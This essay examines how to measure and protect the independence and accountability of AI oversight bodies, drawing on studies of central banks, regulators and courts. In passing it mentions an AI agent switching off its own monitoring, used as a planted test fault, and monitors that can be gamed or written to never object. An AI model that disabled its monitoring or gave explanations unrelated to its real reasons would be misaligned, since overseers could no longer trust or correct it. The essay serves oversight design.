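The closest equivalent in AI is the work of Adan and colleagues, who judged from published documents how independent evaluators were. They asked whether evaluators could choose what to test, publish without restriction, keep testing as new models came out, and test a model aggressively without risking their access. They also recorded authorship separately, because an institute can get credit for a test it could not have run itself. Documents are good evidence of who did what, but rarely show that someone asked an evaluator to soften a paragraph.

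### How far the law predicts practice

Among the 87 regulators Hanretty and Koop studied, the correlation between legal and actual independence was only 0.03. But countries differ in how far people respect the law and how many veto players they have. Once Hanretty and Koop allowed for these differences, regulators with stronger statutes were more independent in practice.

A typical difference in legal independence (one standard deviation) changed actual independence by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. A difference in the rule of law as large as that between Spain and Britain had more than twice the effect. To make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in Western Europe. The evidence for the effect of legal independence is slightly fragile, because it falls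 just short of the usual statistical standard if vulnerability is measured over nine or 12 months after an election instead of six.

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, studied fewer regulators in more detail. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, summarise the finding: legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Among 16 regulators, legal independence explained only 5% of the differences in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, was more independent than its statute suggested, while Sweden's was less so.

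With only 16 cases, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether legal independence makes no difference in practice, translates fully into practice, or has an effect somewhere in between. The scores for individual regulators also may not hold up over time. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, a European review of the financial regulator BaFin warned that BaFin's frequent and detailed reports to the finance ministry increased the risk of political influence.

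Courts have a longer record. Hayo and Voigt (2024), in *Judicial Independence*, used global data from 1950 to 2018 and found that judges very often have less independence in practice than under their constitutions. The gap tended to be smaller in democracies, in countries with a free press, and in countries with more veto players, and larger where corruption was common. Researchers still disagree about how much the law matters. Melton, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, notes that some studies find no relationship between legal protection and independence in practice, while one calls legal protection the most powerful predictor of it.

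In 2003 Feld and Voigt compared 57 countries and found that economic growth was faster where courts were independent in practice, but not where they were independent only on paper. They measured independence in practice partly by how long judges actually stayed in office and whether their pay kept up with inflation. But richer countries may also find it easier to keep their courts independent, so some of the influence could run the other way.

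In the European Union, citizens tend to consider their courts *less* independent in countries that have more of the legal protections meant to secure independence. The protections may do harm, perhaps because politicians respond by interfering in less visible ways, as some governments seem to do when they appoint central bank governors. Or governments may pass such laws mainly to impress foreigners.

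A simpler explanation is that countries write strong protections into law where courts are less independent in practice. Where people generally trust one another, courts tend to be more independent in practice and the law tends to contain fewer protections, probably because few people see a need for them. A country with more protections can therefore have less independent courts, even if every protection helps. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each protection raises independence by half a point out of ten. A trusting country that would score 6.5 without any protections adds three and reaches 8, while a distrustful country that would score 1 adds six and reaches 4.

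This explanation fits the results of Hanretty and Koop, who found a benefit from good statutes only after they controlled for the rule of law. The explanation is probably the best guide to AI as well. A state may pass a strict AI law because its developers have behaved badly, and five years later it may still have more incidents than a state that never needed the law. Comparing the two states would make the law look useless. Comparing the first state before and after the law would be better, though still not conclusive.

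### A plan for AI oversight

Outsiders could judge an AI oversight body by seven things that leave a record. The table gives a warning sign for each and a way someone could hide it.

| What to record | Warning sign | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of the body's head | More than one every four years, or one soon after an election or an unwelcome report | Keep an obedient head, or leave the post empty |
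| Adverse findings per review | Fewer than other bodies report about the same model | Add trivial findings |
| Findings published against the developer's wishes | None, although the developer often objects | Stage disputes about harmless passages |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Overrides with no public explanation | Retrain the AI monitor so that it never objects |
| Refusals of access | Refusals that leave an important question unanswered | Delay instead of refusing, or discourage requests |
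| Largest source's share of income | More than half from one source | Send one donor's money through several foundations |
| Detection of planted faults | A lower rate for companies that pay the body | Warn the body about the test, or plant obvious faults |

The four-year limit comes from the central bank literature. The 50% limit for income is a judgement, and a body that gets 40% of its money from one company could easily be too dependent on it.

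Several of these numbers mean little alone. A developer may never override its monitor because it respects the monitor's objections, or because the monitor never objects. A body that objects ten times in a year and is overridden twice is probably more independent than one that never objects, even though it has more overrides. The record should therefore include every objection, and the body should write each one down before it talks to the developer. The same applies to requests for access, since a list of refusals may be short because evaluators who expected a refusal didn't ask.

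The number of adverse findings also depends on how safe the models are. It is fair to compare two bodies that test the same version of a model, but a body that finds fewer faults this year than last may have tested a safer model. Measures of a body's income should include gifts in kind, such as the free AI use that METR accepted from OpenAI, because a company can withdraw computing power as easily as money.

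To plant a fault, an outside team secretly adds a known problem to the material that the body will check. For example, it might insert a transcript of an agent switching off its own monitoring among thousands of genuine transcripts, then reveal what it did before anyone acts on the finding. Suppose the body catches 18 of 20 planted faults in the records of companies that don't pay it, but only 12 of 20 in the records of one that does. If the body were equally good at both, a difference this large would occur by luck about once in 15 tries, which is suspicious but not conclusive. With the same catch rates and 40 faults in each group, it would occur by luck less than once in 100 tries.

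Planting faults in copies of developers' records and comparing how many an oversight body misses at each developer distinguishes dependence from incompetence better than the other measures do. A body that misses half the faults everywhere needs better staff or software, whereas one that misses them mainly at its best client may be too dependent on that client. Developers have to let someone tamper with the copies, so a law or contract would need to require their cooperation.

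Adding the seven results into one score would be a mistake. Gilardi and Maggetti keep independence from politicians separate from independence from the regulated industry, and AI oversight needs this distinction at least as much. A publicly funded institute whose head has secure tenure might be independent of developers but completely dependent on its minister, and a single score would hide both facts.

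Someone other than the oversight body should collect the data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for published assessments of auditors and their work. Some of these funders would favour particular auditors, so the table should also include their share of the funding. Much of the information is currently private. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deep access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

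### Three bodies on the public record

The next table applies the plan to the American government's testing centre (now called CAISI), METR, and Meta's Oversight Board. The Oversight Board rules on posts rather than AI models, but it has a longer record than any comparable body for AI. "Unknown" marks anything these public facts do not show.

| | US testing centre | METR | Meta's Oversight Board |
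|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of head | At least two since February 2024 | Unknown | Several co-chairs share the job, so the measure fits badly |
| Adverse findings | Security flaws in Chinese models; mostly unknown for American ones | New vulnerabilities in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI | Has overturned Meta in most of its published cases |
| Published against the company's wishes | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI allowed 30 of more than 100 quotations | Unknown |
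| Overrides | The administration paused its public reports in June 2026 | Its findings bind nobody; Anthropic has fixed some of the flaws | Meta has not adopted about a quarter of more than 300 recommendations |
| Refusals of access | Unknown | It could not question the main model in the Hugging Face attack | Meta refused to answer seven of 46 questions in one major case |
| Largest source of income | Congress, probably almost all | Donors; the largest one's share is unknown | Meta, through a trust, almost all |
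| Planted faults | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Oversight Board asked Facebook 46 questions when it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021. Its ruling listed the questions the company had declined to answer, including some about how Facebook's own design might have amplified his posts. Few AI evaluators publish such an exact count of unanswered questions.

The Oversight Board depends on one company for its money, but it has the most complete record because it publishes so much. Oversight bodies have an incentive to publish less, since one that reports every refusal and every rejected recommendation looks weaker than one that reports nothing. An "unknown" is therefore a reason for caution, not a clean result.

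Even the known entries need context. The Oversight Board chooses which cases to hear and prefers difficult ones, so its high rate of rulings against Meta does not show that Meta usually decides wrongly or that the board is unusually brave. OpenAI refused to let METR question one model, but said it had blocked its own researchers from that model too, so the refusal may have had nothing to do with METR.

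The American centre is the only one of the three whose turnover can be estimated, and even that takes some guesswork. Elizabeth Kelly, Chris Fall and Arvind Raman have led it in turn since February 2024, which makes at least two changes in the 34 months to December 2026:

2 / 2.83 ≈ 0.71 changes a year

Counting Collin Burns's four days there raises the rate to 1.06. It is not clear who, if anyone, was formally in charge during the 14 months between Kelly and Burns. An interim head would add a fourth change and raise the rate to 1.41.

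All three figures are far above the central bank threshold of 0.25, and two are above Argentina's 0.93. But Argentina's figure covers 40 years, while these cover only 34 months. An institution whose head changes once every four years on average, with a change equally likely at any time, would still have two or more changes in about 16% of 34-month periods and three or more in about 4%. The lowest count is therefore weak evidence of unusual turnover. The evidence is much stronger only if Burns's four days are included, which is disputed.

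The result for political vulnerability is even more extreme. The White House changed hands once during this period, and the centre's director, Kelly, left within weeks, so the rate is 100%, compared with an average of 9% among European regulators. That figure rests on a single observation, and Kelly may have wanted to leave.

The comparison is also weak because the threshold was meant for central banks, whose governors usually have a fixed term. The centre's director has none and works inside a government department. Frequent changes of director suggest that the job is insecure, but they can't show whether anyone altered a test result. The pause in public reports is better evidence of political control, although it happened only once and security concerns may partly explain it.

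Data from more bodies would make turnover easier to measure. Central bank researchers could draw on dozens of countries over four decades. Adan and colleagues count ten members in the international network of government AI institutes, so three years of records would cover 30 institute-years. A turnover rate of 0.2 a year would produce about six changes of director in that time, and a rate of 0.5 about 15, a difference large enough to notice. For a single institute, planted faults would provide the quickest evidence, because an outside team could plant 40 of them in a month.

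## What independence costs in accountability

An AI oversight body could do well on every measure of independence and still be wrong. Suppose its head has a fixed term, its funding is secure, and no minister may give it instructions. If it halts a safe model by mistake, the same rules that stop a developer from suppressing a valid warning also stop everyone else from correcting the error.

An independent body's mandate can also expand over time. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* gives the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress made financial fraud a crime in 1934, but the commission's own actions made insider trading a crime decades later. Most people probably approve of the result, though officials began the change without a vote. A body created to test whether models can help build biological weapons could similarly start judging whether chatbots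 give balanced answers about politics.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable depends on values as much as on facts. The independent verification organisations (IVOs) that will propose acceptable risk levels in Connecticut need the state's approval, but they are not elected.

Independent officials usually still care what their profession thinks of them, which keeps them honest as long as the profession is right. When it is wrong, they tend to make the same mistake, and so may the colleagues who review their work. AI evaluators are especially exposed to this problem because their profession is small.

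### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

Central banks faced all of these complaints after prices rose much faster than the banks had expected. In June 2022 American consumer prices were 9.1% higher than a year earlier, and British inflation reached 11.1% that October. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England both aim for 2%. For most of 2021 the Federal Reserve had described the rise as largely "transitory", and it kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022.

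Critics blamed policymakers as well as bad luck. In 2020 the Federal Reserve had decided, without a vote in Congress, to tolerate inflation moderately above 2% after periods when it had been too low. A committee of the House of Lords argued in 2023 that a lack of intellectual diversity had contributed to the Bank of England's errors, and worried that the bank's remit had grown too wide. The government itself had added the transition to a low-carbon economy to that remit in 2021. The people in charge faced few consequences. The Senate gave Jerome Powell a second term as the Federal Reserve's chair by 80 votes to 19 in May 2022, when inflation was above 8%.

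The defence is fairly strong. The pandemic had disrupted supply, Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices, and elected governments had spent heavily. Most private forecasters made the same mistake. Once the Federal Reserve acted, inflation fell to 3% by June 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4%. In Turkey, by comparison, the central bank was under political control. The president wanted lower interest rates and had dismissed three of its governors since 2019, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

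The episode seems a better argument for letting outsiders review central banks than for letting ministers set interest rates. The banks corrected their error within about a year because everyone could see that prices were rising too fast. But an AI oversight body that wrongly clears a model may see no comparable sign of its mistake.

### When an unaccountable judge does better

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, worked out when the public does better with officials it cannot remove. In their model, an official makes two decisions in sequence, each between a popular action and an unpopular one. Let p be the chance that the popular action is right, and π the chance that the official wants what the public would want if it knew all the facts. A "judge" keeps her job whatever she does, while a "politician" has to win re-election between the two decisions.

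A judge does what she thinks best both times, so on average she makes 2π right decisions. A politician who badly wants to keep her job chooses the popular action first, whatever she believes. Voters learn nothing about her from this, so her second decision is as likely to be right as a judge's, and she makes p + π right decisions on average. The table assumes p = 0.6 and π = 0.8.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of two |
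|---|---|
| The public, by direct vote | 1.2 |
| A politician who follows public opinion to keep her job | 1.4 |
| A judge | 1.6 |
| A politician who cares more about her legacy than her job | 1.63 |
| A politician whose voters will probably soon learn whether she was right | 1.8 |

Elections work best when voters learn before the next vote whether a decision was right, because even an official with bad aims then has to get the first decision right to stay in office. They work worst when the facts come out late. A politician who intends to follow opinion also has little reason to spend money on learning which action is right, so Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions with slow feedback suit judges or appointed officials.

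AI safety often fits that description. If millions of people want a new model and any harm would appear years later, an official facing an election will be tempted to approve it. But the advantage depends on who the judge is. If capture lowered π to 0.55, the judge would make only 1.1 right decisions, and the public would do better by voting.

Judges also have an advantage when a decision helps most people slightly and hurts a few badly. Suppose an AI system for benefit claims saves 95 people $20 each but wrongly costs five others $1,000 each. The losses total $5,000 and the gains only $1,900, but the system would win a vote by 95 to 5.

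Maskin and Tirole think elected officials should make the most important decisions, partly because officials most want to leave a good legacy when making them, and that unelected officials such as judges should have less discretion. They tentatively suggest that bodies that monitor the government, such as America's official auditor, are usually unelected because a monitor who needed votes would also follow public opinion, and so would do little to expose politicians who did the same.

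A body that only tests models and publishes the results is therefore much easier to justify than one that also controls releases. The testing body's reports help voters find out sooner whether their government was right, so its independence can make elected officials *more* accountable.

### Which tasks suit officials

The judge in that model answers to nobody, but in Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), everyone answers to someone. A politician wants only enough votes to win. A senior official wants to appear as talented as possible to her professional peers, who may one day offer her a job.

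In their model, results depend on talent and effort, and nobody can observe the two separately. When a task is so hard that people differ greatly in their ability to do it, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so the official works harder. The politician works less, because her chance of re-election depends more on how talented she turns out to be than on her effort. Difficult technical tasks therefore suit officials. Both work less when results are hard to measure, so that is not a reason to prefer either.

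Alesina and Tabellini see a stronger role for officials where small, powerful groups have a lot at stake, and for politicians where the losers from a policy need compensation. It is less clear who should divide money. If three voters share a cake, a politician can win by giving two of them half each. An official told to divide it equally would be fairer, but such instructions are hard to write. A study they cite found that in India, a commission of officials using preset criteria such as poverty shared money among the states more fairly than one that included politicians.

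Testing a frontier model looks like a task for officials on nearly all these grounds. But many of the people who can judge an AI evaluator's talent work for developers, and they may not be impressed by a recommendation that costs their employers eight weeks of sales.

### Tucker's conditions for delegation

*Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018) starts from the complaint that "too much government power lies in unelected hands". Tucker held such power himself as a deputy governor of the Bank of England. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he adds that courts cannot solve the problem by checking whether officials obey the law, because citizens still cannot vote those officials out.

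He rejects the most common argument for independent agencies, that they have the experts, because experts can advise a minister, who then decides. In his view, an agency needs independence only when politicians could not be trusted to stick to a policy they chose themselves, and even then it must meet six further conditions. According to Money and Banking, he considers the seven conditions together necessary and sufficient.

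The table applies them to two questions: whether an AI model exceeds an existing danger limit, and how much danger is acceptable.

| Tucker's condition | Does this model exceed the limit? | How much danger is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Yes, once the limit exists | No, because the goal is what they have to decide |
| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major harm | Mostly | No, people disagree and may change their minds after an incident |
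| Politicians would struggle to stick to a settled policy | Yes, especially just before a launch | Partly, since they could loosen the limit for a national champion |
| The tools work, and outside experts can judge them | Partly, because test methods are immature | No test can answer it |
| No big choices about values, winners and losers, or political power | Mostly | No |
| The legislature can oversee the work | Yes, if it sees the results and the errors | Hardly, because it has nothing to check the answer against |
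| Officials care enough about their reputation | Perhaps, though the profession is young | Perhaps |

Suppose legislators forbid the release of any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus. In a trial, 4% of novices succeed at the relevant laboratory tasks without the model and 10% succeed with it. The model exceeds the limit, and a second team could repeat the trial to check. But no trial can show whether doubling was the right limit, because the same model may also help people develop vaccines.

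The two questions are harder to separate when the evidence is uncertain. If the trial suggests that the model multiplies the chance of success by 1.8, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.6, an evaluator must decide how much doubt to accept before clearing the model, which is also a value judgment. Legislators should set both the limit and how sure an evaluator must be that a model is within it.

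Britain divides monetary policy in a similar way, with politicians choosing the inflation target and the Bank of England choosing interest rates. For financial stability, where the goal is vaguer, Tucker suggests setting a limit on how often a crisis may be expected to occur. A legislature could similarly limit the yearly chance of an AI disaster, though nobody can yet estimate that chance well enough to enforce the limit.

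Delegation gets harder to defend as the mandate grows. Tucker considers the American consumer finance regulator an example of too much delegation, and Money and Banking points out that consumer protection provokes intense political disagreement. Kalkar and colleagues want checks on everyday uses of AI, which would face the same difficulty because what counts as a fair hiring decision is much more disputed than whether a model helps someone make a virus. They suggest that lawmakers set the mandate using criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm would be.

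Tucker would also bar an independent agency from imposing ruinous fines. This is awkward for AI oversight because a small fine will not deter a developer that loses $50 million a week by waiting. One solution is for the agency to report the violation and for a court to set the penalty.

### An override at a price

Even with a clear mandate, an independent body will sometimes make a serious mistake. The strict central banker Rogoff proposed, for example, responds too little to a crisis. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) proposes that the government appoint a strict banker but keep the power to dismiss her if it accepts a penalty. The penalty protects her from interference in normal times, but in an extreme crisis the government would accept it, so she has to give way.

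Suppose that halting an AI model costs $50 million a week, and that overriding an evaluator would cause the government political damage and delay equivalent to $100 million. The government would override a mistaken halt that would last eight weeks and cost $400 million, but it would tolerate one that lasted a week and cost $50 million.

In Lohmann's model, the government never overrides the central banker, because the banker can see when it would and gives way just enough to prevent it. An evaluator in the same position might cut an eight-week halt to two weeks so that the government would gain nothing from an override. Outsiders would see no overrides and might wrongly conclude that the evaluator had felt no pressure.

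The government can use the same power for bad reasons. The eight-week halt might be justified because releasing the model now would cause $1 billion in expected harm. But if most of that harm would fall on foreigners or come after the next election, the government might count only $200 million of it. Release would still bring the $400 million, so by its own count the government would gain $200 million, and it would pay the $100 million to override the halt.

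Raising the price of an override to $250 million would stop this, but the government would then leave every mistaken halt of up to five weeks uncorrected. If the government ignored the harm completely, it would gain $400 million from overriding the justified halt, the same amount it gains from correcting the mistaken one, so any price that deterred the first override would also deter the second.

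Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, suggests a way to make the penalty for an override depend on the reason for it. Audiences such as voters, investors or other politicians punish a government for breaking its commitment, and a well-informed audience can punish selfish overrides while forgiving justified ones. But the audiences that can hurt a government most are often the least informed. Voters can remove it but rarely follow the details, and the experts who do have few votes. Lohmann thinks Germany's Bundesbank worked well because it had several audiences, including the public, wage negotiators and regional governments that guarded their right to appoint its council members.

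AI oversight has fewer parties who might object if a government overrode an evaluator. They include hospitals that rely on the evaluator's approval, foreign governments, and the developer's rivals, who would object to anything that helped the developer. These parties can tell a good override from a bad one only if both the evaluator and the government publish their reasons.

Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that overrides work well in practice. Lohmann's result requires a government that can choose both the central banker's preferences and the exact penalty for overruling her. Laws also allow overrides in circumstances that nobody can define precisely, so an opportunistic government can invent an emergency.

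They propose a committee whose members serve overlapping terms and publish their votes. In their model, some members always vote for zero inflation. The others would like to help the economy, but early in their terms they vote strictly to build a reputation, except when a shock is large. The committee is therefore strict in normal times and flexible in a crisis, without government intervention. A panel of AI evaluators could work like this. But the flexible members in the model want what is good for society, whereas a captured evaluator could also build a reputation for strictness on minor updates and then rely on it when clearing the flagship system.

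### Whether accountability improves the work

Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, tested the common assumption that independent agencies work better when they have to account for themselves. They studied competition authorities, which enforce the rules against cartels and monopolies, in 30 rich countries from 2005 to 2014. They scored the authorities' statutes on 18 questions about independence from politicians and 11 about accountability to them, such as whether the agency must send parliament an annual plan, and compared the scores with yearly star ratings from the trade publication *Global Competition Review*.

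Koop and Hanretty found that authorities with more legal independence got better ratings, even after controlling for the authorities' staff, their powers and the general quality of government in their country. More accountability did not improve the ratings. In most versions of the analysis it was associated with slightly worse ones, though this result was less robust. They also found no convincing evidence that independence helps more when an authority is accountable.

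Legislators need not choose between the two, because statutes that gave more independence did not consistently demand less accountability, or more. (The correlation was −0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero.)

The ratings rely heavily on lawyers and economists who deal with the authorities, and only about one in seven of the invited experts took part. They partly measure an agency's standing among professionals, so they can't show whether officials answer only to their profession. The accountability score consists mostly of routine paperwork requirements. Koop and Hanretty suggest that these requirements take time, and that agencies may start to anticipate what politicians want to read. The results are a reason to be sceptical of requiring another annual report, but they don't show whether appeals are useful, because companies could appeal to the courts in every country studied.

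Jordana and Rosas (2014), in *Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making*, studied banking regulators in 81 countries and found that the benefits of independence depend largely on a country's political context.

### Decisions delegated to an AI monitor

Officials are hard to hold to account when they know more than their overseers, and an AI monitor may make this worse. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks to administrative law, the rules that American courts and legislators use to control expert agencies. A judge who knows no chemistry can still check whether an agency stayed within its powers, considered all the evidence and gave its reasons.

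Caputo draws lessons for AI from the rules that govern government agencies. Congress must give an agency a clear principle to follow and be explicit when it delegates a major question. Similarly, people should delegate only specific tasks to an AI system and perhaps keep some decisions for themselves. An agency must also state its real reasons for a decision, not a justification it thought of later, and let affected people, who often know things the experts don't, comment on a proposed rule. Caputo suggests that an AI system could research danger thresholds and propose a number, while an accountable human might still need to accept or reject it. He describes this analysis as preliminary.

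Reasons are the hardest of these to transfer, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with its verdict. Caputo hopes that methods for looking inside models will eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's. The translations that Denamganaï tested often got the details wrong, which suggests that this is some way off.

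An oversight body can do a simpler check with its own copy of the monitor. If the monitor's stated reason for blocking a model is a particular transcript, the body can remove that transcript and run the monitor again. If the verdict stays the same, the transcript was not decisive. The check requires a full record of the evidence, the instructions and the version of the monitor, which an appeal would also need.

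### Who answers when the monitor errs

An AI monitor cannot be held accountable for its mistakes, because nobody can fine it, dismiss it or call it to a hearing. Retraining it may prevent the next error but does not compensate the people harmed by this one. The oversight body that chose to rely on the monitor should therefore be accountable for the monitor's verdicts, much as a hospital is responsible for a scanner it keeps using after the images start to blur.

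Others may share the blame. The supplier should answer for changing the model without telling the body, and the developer for withholding or falsifying records. If the monitor correctly applied a limit that was too loose, the legislators who set the limit should explain it to voters. Contracts should set out who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong, because afterwards each party will have a reason to blame the software.

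Requiring a named person to sign each verdict is a weak safeguard when there are many verdicts, because someone who signs 400 in an eight-hour day has only 72 seconds for each. It would be better to require signatures only for halts, approvals of major models and a random sample of everything else, and to give the signer enough time to disagree with the monitor.

### How much control each tool hands back

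Accountability tools differ in how much power they give back to the people the body is supposed to be independent of. The table lists the tools roughly in order, starting with those that give back the least.

| Tool | What it does about an error | Control handed back | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Helps outsiders find it | Almost none | The body gives vague or invented reasons |
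| Outside review of past work | Finds errors that nobody complained about | Little, if reviewers cannot change verdicts | The government picks hostile or friendly reviewers |
| Hearings before legislators | Makes officials explain it in public | Little, if they come after the decision | Politicians threaten officials over pending cases |
| Appeals | Reverses one decision | Some, to a court or panel | Developers appeal every halt to wear the body down |
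| Sunset dates | End the body's powers unless legislators renew them | A lot, at fixed times | Legislators demand favours before renewal |
| Overrides | Reverse any decision immediately | The most | The government clears a model it wants for itself |

A minister's influence over a decision depends as much on when they intervene as on which tool they use. A minister who telephones the day before the decision has much more influence over it than one who asks for an explanation six months afterwards.

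Appeals are biased toward approval because a developer will appeal against a mistaken halt, but nobody with money at stake will appeal against a mistaken approval. If an oversight body makes ten errors of each kind and appeals correct eight of the halts, two mistaken halts and ten mistaken approvals remain. A body that dislikes losing appeals will also learn to halt fewer models. Outside reviewers should therefore recheck a random share of approvals, and the law could let customers or local governments appeal against approvals.

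Sunset dates can protect an oversight body as well as threaten it. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that rules nobody can change for a fixed period could partly replace the protection from dismissal that many officials have lost. A new director would find it hard to weaken a testing standard fixed for two years, and legislators could still repair it afterwards. But in AI, a good test can become useless within two years, so such a rule should fix who runs the tests and when they publish the results, and leave the tests open to revision.

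### Elected governments and those who fear them

People who want elected governments in charge can point to the stakes. A halt may cost hundreds of millions of dollars or delay a medical discovery, and a mistaken approval may kill people. They can argue that those who bear the consequences should be able to remove whoever made the decision. The Pentagon made a version of this argument in its dispute with Anthropic. The argument applies to evaluators too, especially if most of them share a view about catastrophe that the public does not.

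Voters may prefer to delegate. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of Americans said they would entrust the development of AI guardrails to independent experts. The survey comes from Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, and people who like the idea of independent experts may not accept a particular limit those experts choose. Still, a legislature that delegates model testing is not necessarily defying its voters.

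Those who fear governments most reply that elections restrain a government only while it can lose them. A government could use a powerful model to watch its opponents, or to do the work of officials who would have refused an illegal order. If it can also override the body that checks the model, voters may never get the chance to correct the decision. Foreigners, who may suffer as much from a dangerous model, have no vote. On this view, an occasional mistaken halt is acceptable because it costs $400 million and then ends, while a government that has made itself impossible to remove may last for decades.

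This fear is a good reason to limit overrides but a weak reason to give an oversight body unlimited power, since officials whom nobody can remove could also misuse control over the strongest models. A body that can only measure danger and delay a release is much less threatening than one that can also decide how people use the model. Under Tucker's condition, unelected officials would not make choices that shift political power, but a government is also a poor judge of a model that might help it stay in office.

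The case for letting a government override a halt is therefore strongest for ordinary commercial models and weakest for models the government itself plans to use in policing, surveillance or elections. To override a halt on one of these, the law could require the government to get the consent of a court, or of a legislative majority that includes the opposition. Mistaken halts would then take longer to correct, even when the police or the army urgently needed the model.
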